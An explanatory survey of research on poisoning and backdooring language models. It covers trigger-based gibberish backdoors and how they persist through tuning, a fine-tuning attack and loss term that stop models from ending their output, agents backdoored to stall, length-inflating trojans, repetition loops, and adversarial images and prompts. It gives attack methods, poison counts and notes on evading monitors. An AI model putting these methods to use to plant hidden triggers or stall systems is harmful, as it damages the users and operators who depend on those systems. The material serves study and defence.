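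Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poison documents fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset three times with each poison count (100, 250 and 500 documents), which made 72 models.

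A poison document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested the pretrained models directly, by having them continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, so the poison documents did not need to look like chats.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, well above the threshold of 50 for a successful attack. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The share of the largest model's data that the attacker controlled was tiny:

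- poison tokens: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000
- training tokens: 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion
- share: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model was therefore just as easy to poison, although its data contained more than 20 times as much clean text for each poison document.

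"Near-constant" fairly describes the number of poison documents needed, but the four model sizes did not behave identically. Anthropic, which ran the study with the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published graphs of the attack's progress during training. With 500 poison documents, all four sizes started to fail about a quarter of the way through training, after seeing about 125 of them. With 250, the two largest started to fail a little past halfway, and the smallest at about three quarters. By the end of training, the smallest model's perplexity had risen by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

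### Why the count matters more than the share

The most natural explanation is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. The model learns what to do after the trigger from the poison documents, and training on billions of clean tokens may gradually weaken that association but does not contradict it.

Poison without a trigger behaves differently, because it competes with clean data over the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. If ε is the share of the training data that is poisoned, they define the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and find that it roughly follows a power law:

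Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

In theory, the exponent a should be 2. A small share of poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε. The best parameters for clean data are at a smooth minimum of the loss, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Reducing the poison to a tenth would then reduce the damage to a hundredth. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. They propose that rare but influential examples in the data break the smoothness assumption. Whatever the exponent, an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything must control a share of the data, and diluting the poison helps the defender.

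Fine-tuning follows the same pattern as pretraining for attacks with a trigger. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the harmful-compliance payload. If n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison examples, the success rate is approximately

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, the attack succeeds 50% of the time with about 17 poison examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. They saw a similar pattern when they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poison examples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They did not fine-tune any model to produce gibberish.

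In the smallest of those datasets, however, the required number fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made each training step 16 times as large.

It is also unclear whether documents are the right thing to count. Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as the attacker's target, but their comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain only about a thirtieth of the poison text Souly and colleagues used. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could make the page longer, which assumes that the amount of text is what matters.

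In one of the language-switching experiments, however, the attack needed more poison in total when Souly and colleagues packed more into each batch. Models update their parameters once per batch of training examples, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If that is right, one enormous page would have less effect than the same text spread over many pages.

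### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not instruction-tune their gibberish models, and they state that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic tuning. To study how a different backdoor fades, they took a checkpoint from halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps.

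The success rate fell slowly. In a related run, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each doubling removed about the same amount. The speed of the decline also depended on how the poison had been spread through training, but the researchers tried only three arrangements and found no clear rule.

Meanwhile, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. If the poisoned data comes early in pretraining, the backdoor may therefore end up weaker but harder to find.

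Training that directly opposes the payload works much faster. The same researchers tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know the payload would have no reason to write this dataset. It is also unclear why training on English answers can override a switch to German, while thousands of coherent answers did not override a switch to random characters in the OLMo experiments. No study has directly compared the two payloads under the same tuning.

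Studies of backdoors planted during fine-tuning have had equally mixed results. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost completely removed a simple backdoor from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference tuning deactivated a harmful-compliance backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean supervised tuning only reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. After later reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence.

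Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. In one variant of the agent experiments, the backdoor's success rate rose from 51% to 70% during clean reinforcement learning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes the same effect in models whose backdoor was almost inactive beforehand. Developers who test a model only before that stage could therefore miss the backdoor. The danger is probably smaller for random text, since reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, and gibberish would rarely earn any.

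### Whether 250 documents would survive tuning

Neither of the two main studies on random text established that 250 web pages could make a finished chatbot produce gibberish, though their results are often read together that way. The smallest amount of poison that clearly survived tuning in the OLMo models was a million tokens, while the 250 documents contained 420,000. The combined attack is still plausible, because that gap is not large and the two studies used documents that differed in form.

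Planting a command was less effective, even with ten times as many documents. Hu and colleagues reduced their prose poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents. After all the tuning, their largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single training run, and a command is harder to reproduce than random text.

*Replication Guide*, a document in a code repository, explains how to test directly whether a gibberish backdoor planted with 250 documents survives instruction tuning in a 190-million-parameter version of OLMo. The experiment compares a clean model with one that had the poison documents in its pretraining data and one poisoned after clean pretraining. But the model trains on only 3.8 billion tokens, so poison documents as long as the original ones would make up about 0.011% of the data, more than ten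 times the rate that survived tuning in the earlier OLMo models. The backdoor could survive in this experiment and still disappear from a much larger model.

It is also unknown whether these results hold for larger models, since the largest model in these experiments on random text had 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a 24-billion-parameter French-English model whose developers planted harmless triggers for researchers to study. The triggers switched the language of the output about 99% of the time, but the developers used 25,600 poison examples for each trigger, about 100 times the 250 used in the random-text experiments.

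Smaller experiments give conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which covers a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poison examples than a 1.5-billion one. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for certain brands in pretraining, larger models lost more of it during instruction tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size for gibberish.

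## Fine-tuning a model so that it does not stop

Unlike attacks that produce random text or stray letters, the attack by Gao and colleagues targets a model's decision to stop writing, which depends on the probability of a single end-of-text token. Attacks of this kind predate chatbots: researchers had found that tiny changes to a sentence could keep a machine-translation system from producing that token, according to a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

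Those attacks, and later ones on chatbots, relied on misspellings or strings of meaningless characters. Gao and colleagues were concerned with robots and cars that take spoken commands, and misspellings are hard to say aloud, so they first tested how much text an attacker could get by asking for endless output in plain words.

### Asking for endless text

They wrote five kinds of requests, asking the model to repeat a phrase, extend a recursive pattern, count, write a long article or reproduce source code. Each request came in five versions that specified lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 words, lines or repetitions. They sent the resulting 125 requests to seven models.

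Every model's average answer was shorter than 2,000 tokens. GPT-4o averaged about 440, and LLaMA-2-7B, which gave the longest answers, averaged about 1,830. Asking for more text did not make the answers longer. GPT-4o's answers averaged 372 tokens when the request specified 1,000 and 348 when it specified 16,000.

Answer lengths varied widely around these averages, however. GPT-4 answered the repetition requests with about ten tokens, which suggests that it refused them. When asked to count 2,000 numbers or more, GPT-3.5 continued until it reached its output cap of 4,096 tokens. LLaMA-2-7B averaged more than 3,000 tokens on most of the repetition and counting requests. So plain requests could already produce very long answers from some older models if the text followed a simple pattern.

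### The longest answers in the tuning data

Gao and colleagues attribute the short answers to instruction tuning, in which long answers are rare. Their explanation builds on *LongWriter*, in which Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted models to write longer articles and found that eight leading models all stopped at around 2,000 words.

To find out why, Bai and colleagues made three tuning sets from 180,000 conversations, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They tuned a separate copy of the open model GLM-4-9B on each set. The longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The second and third sets differed by only 1.9% of the original conversations, but those few longer answers doubled the maximum output length. When the researchers added 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the tuning data, existing models produced outputs of more than 10,000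 words.

Pretraining had exposed these models to much longer texts, so they could write longer answers. But every answer in the tuning data ended by a certain length, and the models had evidently learned to give the end-of-text token a high probability by that point.

Gao and colleagues tested the same idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used ten examples, the fewest the service accepts. Nine were ordinary, and one had a long, repetitive answer whose length they varied. The longer this answer was, the more text the tuned model produced when asked to repeat something. Its answers to the other four kinds of request did not get longer.

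This last result suggests that the limit depends on the kind of request. If a single limit applied to all answers, one very long example should have made articles longer too. The experiment with GLM-4-9B could not have shown this, because it removed long answers of every kind at once.

### One long example among ten

For the main attack, Gao and colleagues made the repetitive answer as long as the output cap of 16,384 tokens allowed. The tuning cost less than a dollar. They then sent the model 100 requests for repetition and compared it with a copy tuned on ten ordinary examples. The average answer was 488.9 tokens for the ordinary copy of GPT-4o and 16,384 for the attacked one. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the averages were 584.2 and 16,384. So all 100 answers from each attacked model reached the cap.

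The poisoned GPT-4o appeared unchanged on ordinary prompts. GPT-4, as the judge, rated answers to two standard sets of prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The poisoned model scored 9.4 and 9.3, the same as the clean copy, and its answers were about as long as before.

However, the test requests were for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions of a short symbol, so a model that followed them exactly would also have written many thousands of tokens. In a sense, the clean model, with 489 tokens, followed the requests less closely. The poisoned model repeated the right symbol but kept writing until it reached the cap, whatever number the request contained, which is better evidence of a fault.

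The attack is also much narrower than a general collapse. It has no hidden trigger and works only when someone explicitly asks for repetition. It overrides the output length limit that the model learned in tuning but not the cap set by the surrounding software, so *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) is only partly right to describe it as circumventing output length constraints.

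In tests on GPT-4o mini, a single counting example also produced answers that reached the cap, but less reliably when the request contained a different number. A single long example of a recursive pattern, an article or source code did not, even when the test repeated the request from the poison example. Those answers averaged 396, 1,433 and 157 tokens respectively. With three or five poison examples out of ten, recursive patterns also reached the cap, but articles and code still did not.

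A loop is probably easier to teach than a long article, because each new token in a loop follows the same rule as the last, while an article needs new material in every paragraph. One example may be enough for a model to learn to continue a loop. Bai and colleagues got models to write very long articles, but used thousands of examples.

It is unclear how well the attack would work outside this set-up. Customers normally pay for the text their tuned models produce, so an attacker who poisons only their own copy gains little. The attack is more worrying if a company tunes a model on examples from outsiders and then opens it to the public, but such a company would probably use more than ten examples. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, suggests starting with 50.

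Gao and colleagues never used a larger dataset in this part of their work, so the poison always made up at least a tenth of the examples. Its share of the text was far larger. If the nine ordinary answers averaged 300 tokens, the poisoned answer would account for about 86% of the answer tokens. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken their fine-tuning attacks, but those attacks needed many more than one poisoned example. Nobody has tested whether one long answer would still work among a thousand ordinary ones.

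### Suppressing the end-of-text token

A model publisher controls the training procedure as well as the data, so it can make ordinary prompts cause endless answers. Gao and colleagues tested this on four open models. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and poisoned 1% of the examples. The trigger was a short, slightly ungrammatical phrase that named a year.

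Deleting the end-of-text token from the poison answers, the obvious method, did not make LLaMA-2-7B's answers longer. With the trigger in the prompt, the poisoned model's answers averaged 135 tokens, the same as the clean model's. Without the token, the poison answers no longer train the model to stop, but they do not train it to continue either, because nothing follows their last word in the training data. The other 99% of the examples still train it to stop.

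Gao and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises the end-of-text token directly. If qᵢ is the probability of that token at position i of a poison answer with K tokens, the new term is

L₁ = (1/K) × Σ log qᵢ

and the full loss for the poison answer is

L = λL₁ + L₂

where L₂ is the ordinary loss for predicting the answer and λ sets the strength of the new term. Training makes L as small as possible, and log qᵢ becomes more and more negative as qᵢ approaches zero. The term covers every position because nobody can predict where the model would otherwise have stopped. Clean examples keep the ordinary loss, so the model continues to end its answers normally when the trigger is absent.

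A short calculation shows why this works so much better than deletion. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. Let z be the score of the end-of-text token, and q its probability. At a position where the correct next token is an ordinary word y, the slopes of the two losses with respect to z are

- ordinary loss: ∂(−log p(y))/∂z = q
- added term: ∂(log q)/∂z = 1 − q

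Training lowers z in proportion to the slope. In the middle of an answer, q might be 0.001. The ordinary loss then pushes z down with a strength of 0.001. If λ is 1, the added term pushes it down with a strength of 0.999, about a thousand times as much. As q gets smaller, the ordinary push fades but the added one hardly changes, so training keeps lowering the token's probability long after it has become unlikely.

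A third method falls between these two. It leaves the loss function unchanged but makes each poison answer a short stretch of repetition, recursion or counting without an end-of-text token. The table shows the average answer length, in tokens, when Gao and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary prompts from the WizardLM set.

| Poison answers | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
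|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 135 | 117 | 153 | 125 |
| Ordinary answers, end-of-text token deleted | 135 | 107 | 152 | 2,843 |
| Repetition, end-of-text token deleted | 4,485 | 4,276 | 8,349 | 9,636 |
| Ordinary answers, token deleted, loss term added | 16,384 | 13,658 | 15,566 | 16,384 |

Deletion alone harmed some models. It lengthened Mistral-7B's answers more than twentyfold, and it had a similar effect on LLaMA-2-7B once poisoned examples made up 5% of the data. Gao and colleagues do not explain why.

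The attack reached full strength once the repetitive answers in the tuning data exceeded about five tokens, yet the tuned model produced answers of several thousand tokens. The length of the tuning data can't explain this. A more likely reason is that a loop, once started, makes its own continuation more probable, and that the poisoned data contained no example of a loop ending.

The LLaMA models' loops stopped not far beyond the longest text Meta designed each model to handle, which is 4,096 tokens for LLaMA-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA-3. Exceeding that length may have broken the pattern, but this could be a coincidence, since Mistral-7B can handle much longer texts and its loops still averaged fewer than 10,000 tokens.

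With the added loss term, LLaMA-2-7B wrote four times as much text as its design allows. The experiment measured only the length of these answers, but they probably did not stay coherent for that long.

On LLaMA-2-7B, the attack had no effect when λ, the strength of the term, was 0.001. It produced 13,580 tokens at 0.01 and always reached the cap at 0.1. A poisoning rate of 0.1%, or around 50 examples, was also enough to reach the cap every time. At a rate of 10%, answers to prompts without the trigger averaged 392 tokens, about three times their normal length. At the standard rate of 1%, these answers had a normal length and the same quality score as the clean model's answers, 5.7 out of 10.

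The attack worked equally well when the trigger came at the start of the prompt and when the trigger was a meaningless string of letters. Gao and colleagues' trigger phrase resembles an ordinary reference to a year, so a user might set off the behaviour by accident, but they did not measure near-trigger accuracy.

### Agents that get stuck

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or clicking on a website. It can become unavailable without writing a long answer, because a single short command may be enough to keep it busy. Gao and colleagues planted three such commands:

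- A coding agent wrote a program containing an endless loop and ran it.
- An agent working in a computer's command line told the system to wait for about 28 hours.
- A shopping agent chose a product whose purchase button did not work, and kept trying to buy it.

The coding agents, built on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, did this in 100% of tests with the trigger. Without the trigger, they solved about as many problems as before. The command-line agents did so in 90% of tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100% with a 13-billion-parameter model. For the shopping agents, the rates were 97.2% and 100%, respectively.

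The last two kinds of agent needed far more poison, which made up 20% of their tuning data, compared with 1% for the coding agents. When Gao and colleagues reduced it to 5%, the attack's success rates against the larger model fell to 80% on command-line tasks and 75% on shopping tasks. Attacks on the coding agents weakened only when the poison was cut to 0.1%, and then only on one of two sets of problems. The success rate fell to 22.6% on that set but was still 97.8% on the other. The tests of the shopping agents were probably small, as their reported rates of 75.0%, 83.3% and 97.2% match 27, 30 and 35 successes in 36 attempts.

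These rates measure how often the agent took the planted action. They don't measure how long the system stayed blocked, which depends on the software around the model. For example, a time limit on programs would stop the endless loop. The shopping attack also requires someone to place the faulty product on the site first, but the trigger can be in the product listing, so the user never has to type it.

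In all of these cases, the agents' text is a short, well-formed command that the attacker chose in advance. The attack resembles the planted commands of Hu and colleagues more than an endless answer. The text is not degenerate and ends normally, so a monitor that looks for loops or excessive length in it would miss the attack.

Agents can also stall without poisoned training. In *LoopTrap* (2026), text injected into an agent's task made the agent take two to four times as many steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that agents that operate a computer sometimes start background processes with no clear condition for ending them, even when nobody is attacking.

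### Longer answers that still make sense

Later attacks mostly aim for effects that are harder to notice than endless text. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) targets reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The trigger is a rare word, which the attacker can repeat for a stronger effect. For each poison example, another language model added one or two superfluous checks to a correct line of reasoning, depending on how often the trigger appeared.

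On a set of school mathematics problems, the reasoning of a poisoned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model grew from 135 tokens without the trigger to 315 with one copy of it and 458 with two. Accuracy also rose, from 66% without the trigger to 80% with two copies, so the supposedly redundant checks may have been useful.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, planted a similar backdoor in four Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. They altered 2% of the examples that asked for a brief summary, adding a trigger and replacing the brief summary with a long one. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and those of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The text remained fluent and faithful to the source.

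The length of the poison answers again mattered. In the training data, the long legal summaries were about five times as long as the short ones, and the long news summaries about three times as long. The backdoor had a larger effect on the legal dataset, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn how long to write from their tuning examples.

Li and colleagues also tried a request for brevity as the trigger, using the word "briefly" in place of "tersely". Other words with the same meaning then also set off the backdoor. Clean models wrote somewhat more in response to those words too, but the poisoned models wrote much more. An honest user could therefore easily set off the attack by asking for a short answer, but may not recognise it as a backdoor.

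Neither attack produces degenerate output, and both cost the victim much less per answer than the loss term of Gao and colleagues. That term made LLaMA-2-7B's answers about 120 times as long, compared with roughly seven times for the longest summaries. Yi and colleagues present their attack as stealthier, since a user who receives a correct answer has little reason to complain.

Both studies used open models. No published work appears to have repeated the one-example attack on a commercial model newer than GPT-4o. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observe that most research on runaway output requires access to a model's internals, which makes commercial systems difficult to study. They also observe that this research usually compares model sizes within one family instead of successive generations. The original finding that plain requests yield fewer than 2,000 tokens may also be out of date, because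 reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they begin their answer.

### What fine-tuning services check

OpenAI tests each tuned model for 13 categories of harmful content, including hate, violence and instructions for crime. If too many answers in one category fail, the company blocks the model from use. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks of the training data and the finished model for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm.

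None of the published categories covers length, repetition or failure to stop. A harmless word repeated thousands of times fits none of them, so a poison example like the one used on GPT-4o would probably still pass, though the companies may run other checks that they do not disclose. OpenAI tells customers to evaluate tuned models themselves, but a customer who tests only ordinary prompts would see normal scores, as Gao and colleagues did.

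OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from all customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a poisoned one could stay in use for some time. The closure does not affect model publishers, who can download an open model and tune it on their own hardware with any loss they choose.

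## Repetition loops and the prompts that cause them

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, models trained on poisoned answers containing a few tokens of repetition learned to loop for thousands of tokens. A little training could have this large an effect because language models are already prone to looping. Clean models loop on ordinary requests, and an attacker can sometimes make them loop using only a crafted prompt or image.

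### How a loop sustains itself

Because a model's own output is part of the text it predicts from, each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of leaving a loop in the first round. If that chance stayed constant, the loop would last ten rounds on average, but if it halved after every round, the model would have an 81% chance of never leaving.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that very little repetitive training data can produce this effect. They trained a small model on routes through an artificial network, where each step either moved towards a goal or jumped back to the start. In one version, one training route in 1,000 only went back and forth near the start. These routes barely changed the model's behaviour at first, but the longer the model went back and forth, the more likely it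 was to continue, until the probability approached 1. When trained without those routes, the model had a roughly constant probability of continuing. Real pretraining data also contains some text that repeats itself many times, so language models may learn to loop in the same way.

The method of choosing tokens matters too. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which adjusts the model's probabilities before the software picks a token:

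adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. At zero, a model stays in a repetition loop as long as the repeated token is even slightly more likely than every alternative.

As Pipis and colleagues recount, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition in 2020 by showing that low-temperature decoding can make text generic and repetitive. In 2023 Huayang Li and colleagues linked repetition in models' output to repetition in their training data. Looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training data is full of restatements, second thoughts and restarts.

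### Loop rates in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from a US school mathematics competition and sampled 20 answers to each. They counted an answer as a loop only if the same long sequence appeared at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, every model looped, at rates from 4% of answers for QwQ-32B to 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which is why most providers advise against running these models at low temperatures.

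Smaller models in a family looped more than larger ones. Models trained on the output of another model (students) also looped more than the model they were trained on (their teacher). The smallest student of QwQ-32B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the excess must come from errors in what the student learned.

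Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant link between looping and model size. They built a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. They counted numerical loops, in which the model repeats a pattern of digits, and statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of loop for some of the models they tested.

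| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5.0% | 0.3% |
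| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% |

These figures partly reconcile the two studies. Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, while numerical loops show no such trend. The earlier study probably recorded mostly repeated sentences, since its models were writing out arguments.

The two commercial models at the bottom of the table looped least, and neither looped at all on two standard benchmarks. Both date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

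### Hard steps and easy ones

Why would errors in learning produce loops instead of ordinary mistakes? Pipis and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested in their artificial network.

In the first, a hard step competes with an easy one. Suppose that at a fork with five paths, the teacher takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. The student easily learns how to go back, but it can't tell which of the five paths is correct. The best it can do is divide the 0.7 equally among them, which gives each path 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is now the likeliest single step, so under greedy decoding the student returns to the start every time it reaches the fork. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the student confuses n hard ones, it loops whenever

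p > (1 − p)/n

In the experiment, the greedy model reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, worse than the 20% it would have achieved by guessing a path. Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to turn back, and at a temperature of 1 it would go back from the fork only 30% of the time. But it still can't identify the correct path, and its accuracy rose only to about the level of guessing.

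Something similar seems to happen in real models. The smallest student of QwQ-32B was asked for the probability that a certain letter would appear in the last of six alphabetically sorted pairs. It stated that each pair was in alphabetical order, then repeated this until it ran out of tokens. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and QwQ-32B each continue it five times. The student looped every time, while QwQ-32B never looped and made progress on the problem. This explanation also fits the finding that hard problems cause more loops, as the same student looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

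The second explanation requires only small errors. If five paths are equally good, the student should give each a probability of 0.2, but it gives slightly more to one or two, usually the same ones each time it returns to the fork. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice. The model then took its most probable path about 12 times per trial on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. With some randomness, it reached the goal in about 99%. Raising the temperature therefore remedies looping when the errors are small, but only partly helps when the model lacks the step it needs.

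The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated indefinitely that they were about to present it. This looks more like a failure to stop, which neither explanation obviously covers.

### What happens inside the model

Duan and colleagues observed that just before a statement loop, models begin many sentences with words such as "Wait" and "But" and repeat the same ideas in different words. By the time exact repetition starts, the model's internal activity is almost identical from one round to the next, and its attention heads draw mainly on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. When those recent tokens are repetitive, this attention pattern helps keep the loop going.

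In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention causes loops or is just a symptom of them. They gave five reasoning models inputs that provoke runaway reasoning, and found that attention shifted towards recent output as a loop developed. When they adjusted attention towards its normal pattern while the models were running, the average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. This suggests that attention partly causes loops, though most still occurred after the correction.

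Other studies have looked for smaller components and identified neurons that promote repetition, and attention heads that copy whatever followed a token the last time it appeared. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, later tried to stop loops by permanently editing such components in four of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models.

These models sometimes loop when asked for long factual lists, even at a temperature of 0.7. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got the first 47 entries mostly right, then gave "Volans" for every remaining number. With its thinking mode off, it looped in seven of eight attempts at this list. The four models together looped in about 10% of 512 answers to eight such requests.

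In E2B, reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers that the researchers had used to choose the edit. The edit worked less well on other prompts and random seeds, where it removed five of six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four in 96 answers. The model also finished only 81 of those 96 answers, compared with 90 without the edit.

Larger edits worked better. Disabling three neurons in the E4B model cut loops from 18 to 2 out of 96 new tests, and disabling 1,062 neurons in the 31-billion-parameter model cut them from 13 to 3. Editing a second neuron in E2B reduced its loops to one, though its lists became less complete. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit worked no better than random edits of the same size.

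Lazaridis and colleagues do not claim to have found a general loop mechanism. When they repeated their search on other looping answers from the same model, they found different neurons. An edit also can't supply a fact the model lacks. When allowed longer answers, the two larger models often stopped repeating themselves word for word but kept correcting the same uncertain fact until they reached the length limit.

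### Images that make a model loop

An attacker can create the conditions that favour a loop. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LingoLoop Attack* to four unpoisoned models that answer questions about images. They slightly changed the pixels of ordinary photographs and left the question unchanged.

The changes are meant to lower the probability of the end-of-text token, especially after punctuation, where answers normally end. They are also meant to reduce the size of the model's internal signals, which the researchers had found to be smaller and less varied when output was repetitive. An attacker needs full access to the model's parameters to calculate the changes.

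The table gives average answer lengths, in tokens, for 200 photographs with a cap of 1,024.

| Model | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 1,020 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 798 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 554 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B took an average of 33 seconds per answer instead of about two, and used 16 times as much energy. When Fu and colleagues raised the cap to 32,000 tokens, the model averaged about 23,800 tokens on one set of photographs and 23,100 on another. The second average is 367 times the normal length. This is the paper's headline result, but it depends heavily on the cap.

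Most of the extra length came from suppressing the end-of-text token. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppression alone produced 927 tokens, and encouraging repetition alone produced 562. Together they produced 964, and refining the search raised this to the full 1,024-token cap. Loops may matter more at higher caps, where the model would otherwise have to keep generating new content.

The altered photographs also affected answers to unrelated questions. When asked which planet is closest to the Sun, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly named Mercury, added a paragraph of facts and ended with a long run of repeated hashtags about space. But answers to such questions averaged 129 to 209 tokens, far below the 2,048-token cap the researchers had designed the images for.

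The attack is much weaker against a model the attacker can't inspect. Photographs altered for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the 32-billion-parameter one write 357 tokens instead of 195, while random noise alone made it write 231. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the photographs produced 23% and 31% more words than an earlier attack did, but an increase of that size is not evidence of a loop. Fu and colleagues report that the attack also got past several filters and common settings that discourage repetition.

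### Prompts that delay the end

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* measures what an attacker can achieve using only text, without access to the model's internals. One method searches for openings of three to seven English words. The other trains a small separate model to write longer openings of up to 64 tokens. Most models in the benchmark are only pretrained, so they have not been trained to end an answer as a chatbot does. The two instruction-tuned models are Phi-3-mini and Llama-2-13b-chat, both designed for texts of about 4,000 tokens.

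With the short openings, Phi-3-mini wrote more than its designed length in 52% of trials and reached the cap of four times that length in 6.8%. With ordinary instructions, the rates were 4% and 0.1%. Directly asking the model to write forever was less effective than the short openings, at 33% and 0.5%.

The trained attacker had a far larger effect. It raised Phi-3-mini's average output from 2,687 tokens to 11,061, and 46% of the model's answers reached the cap without an end-of-text token. Llama-2-13b-chat's output rose from 369 tokens to 2,055 but never reached the cap. The attacker had trained only against a plain Llama-2 model, so its openings evidently carried over to Phi-3-mini and affected it even more than the model they were written for.

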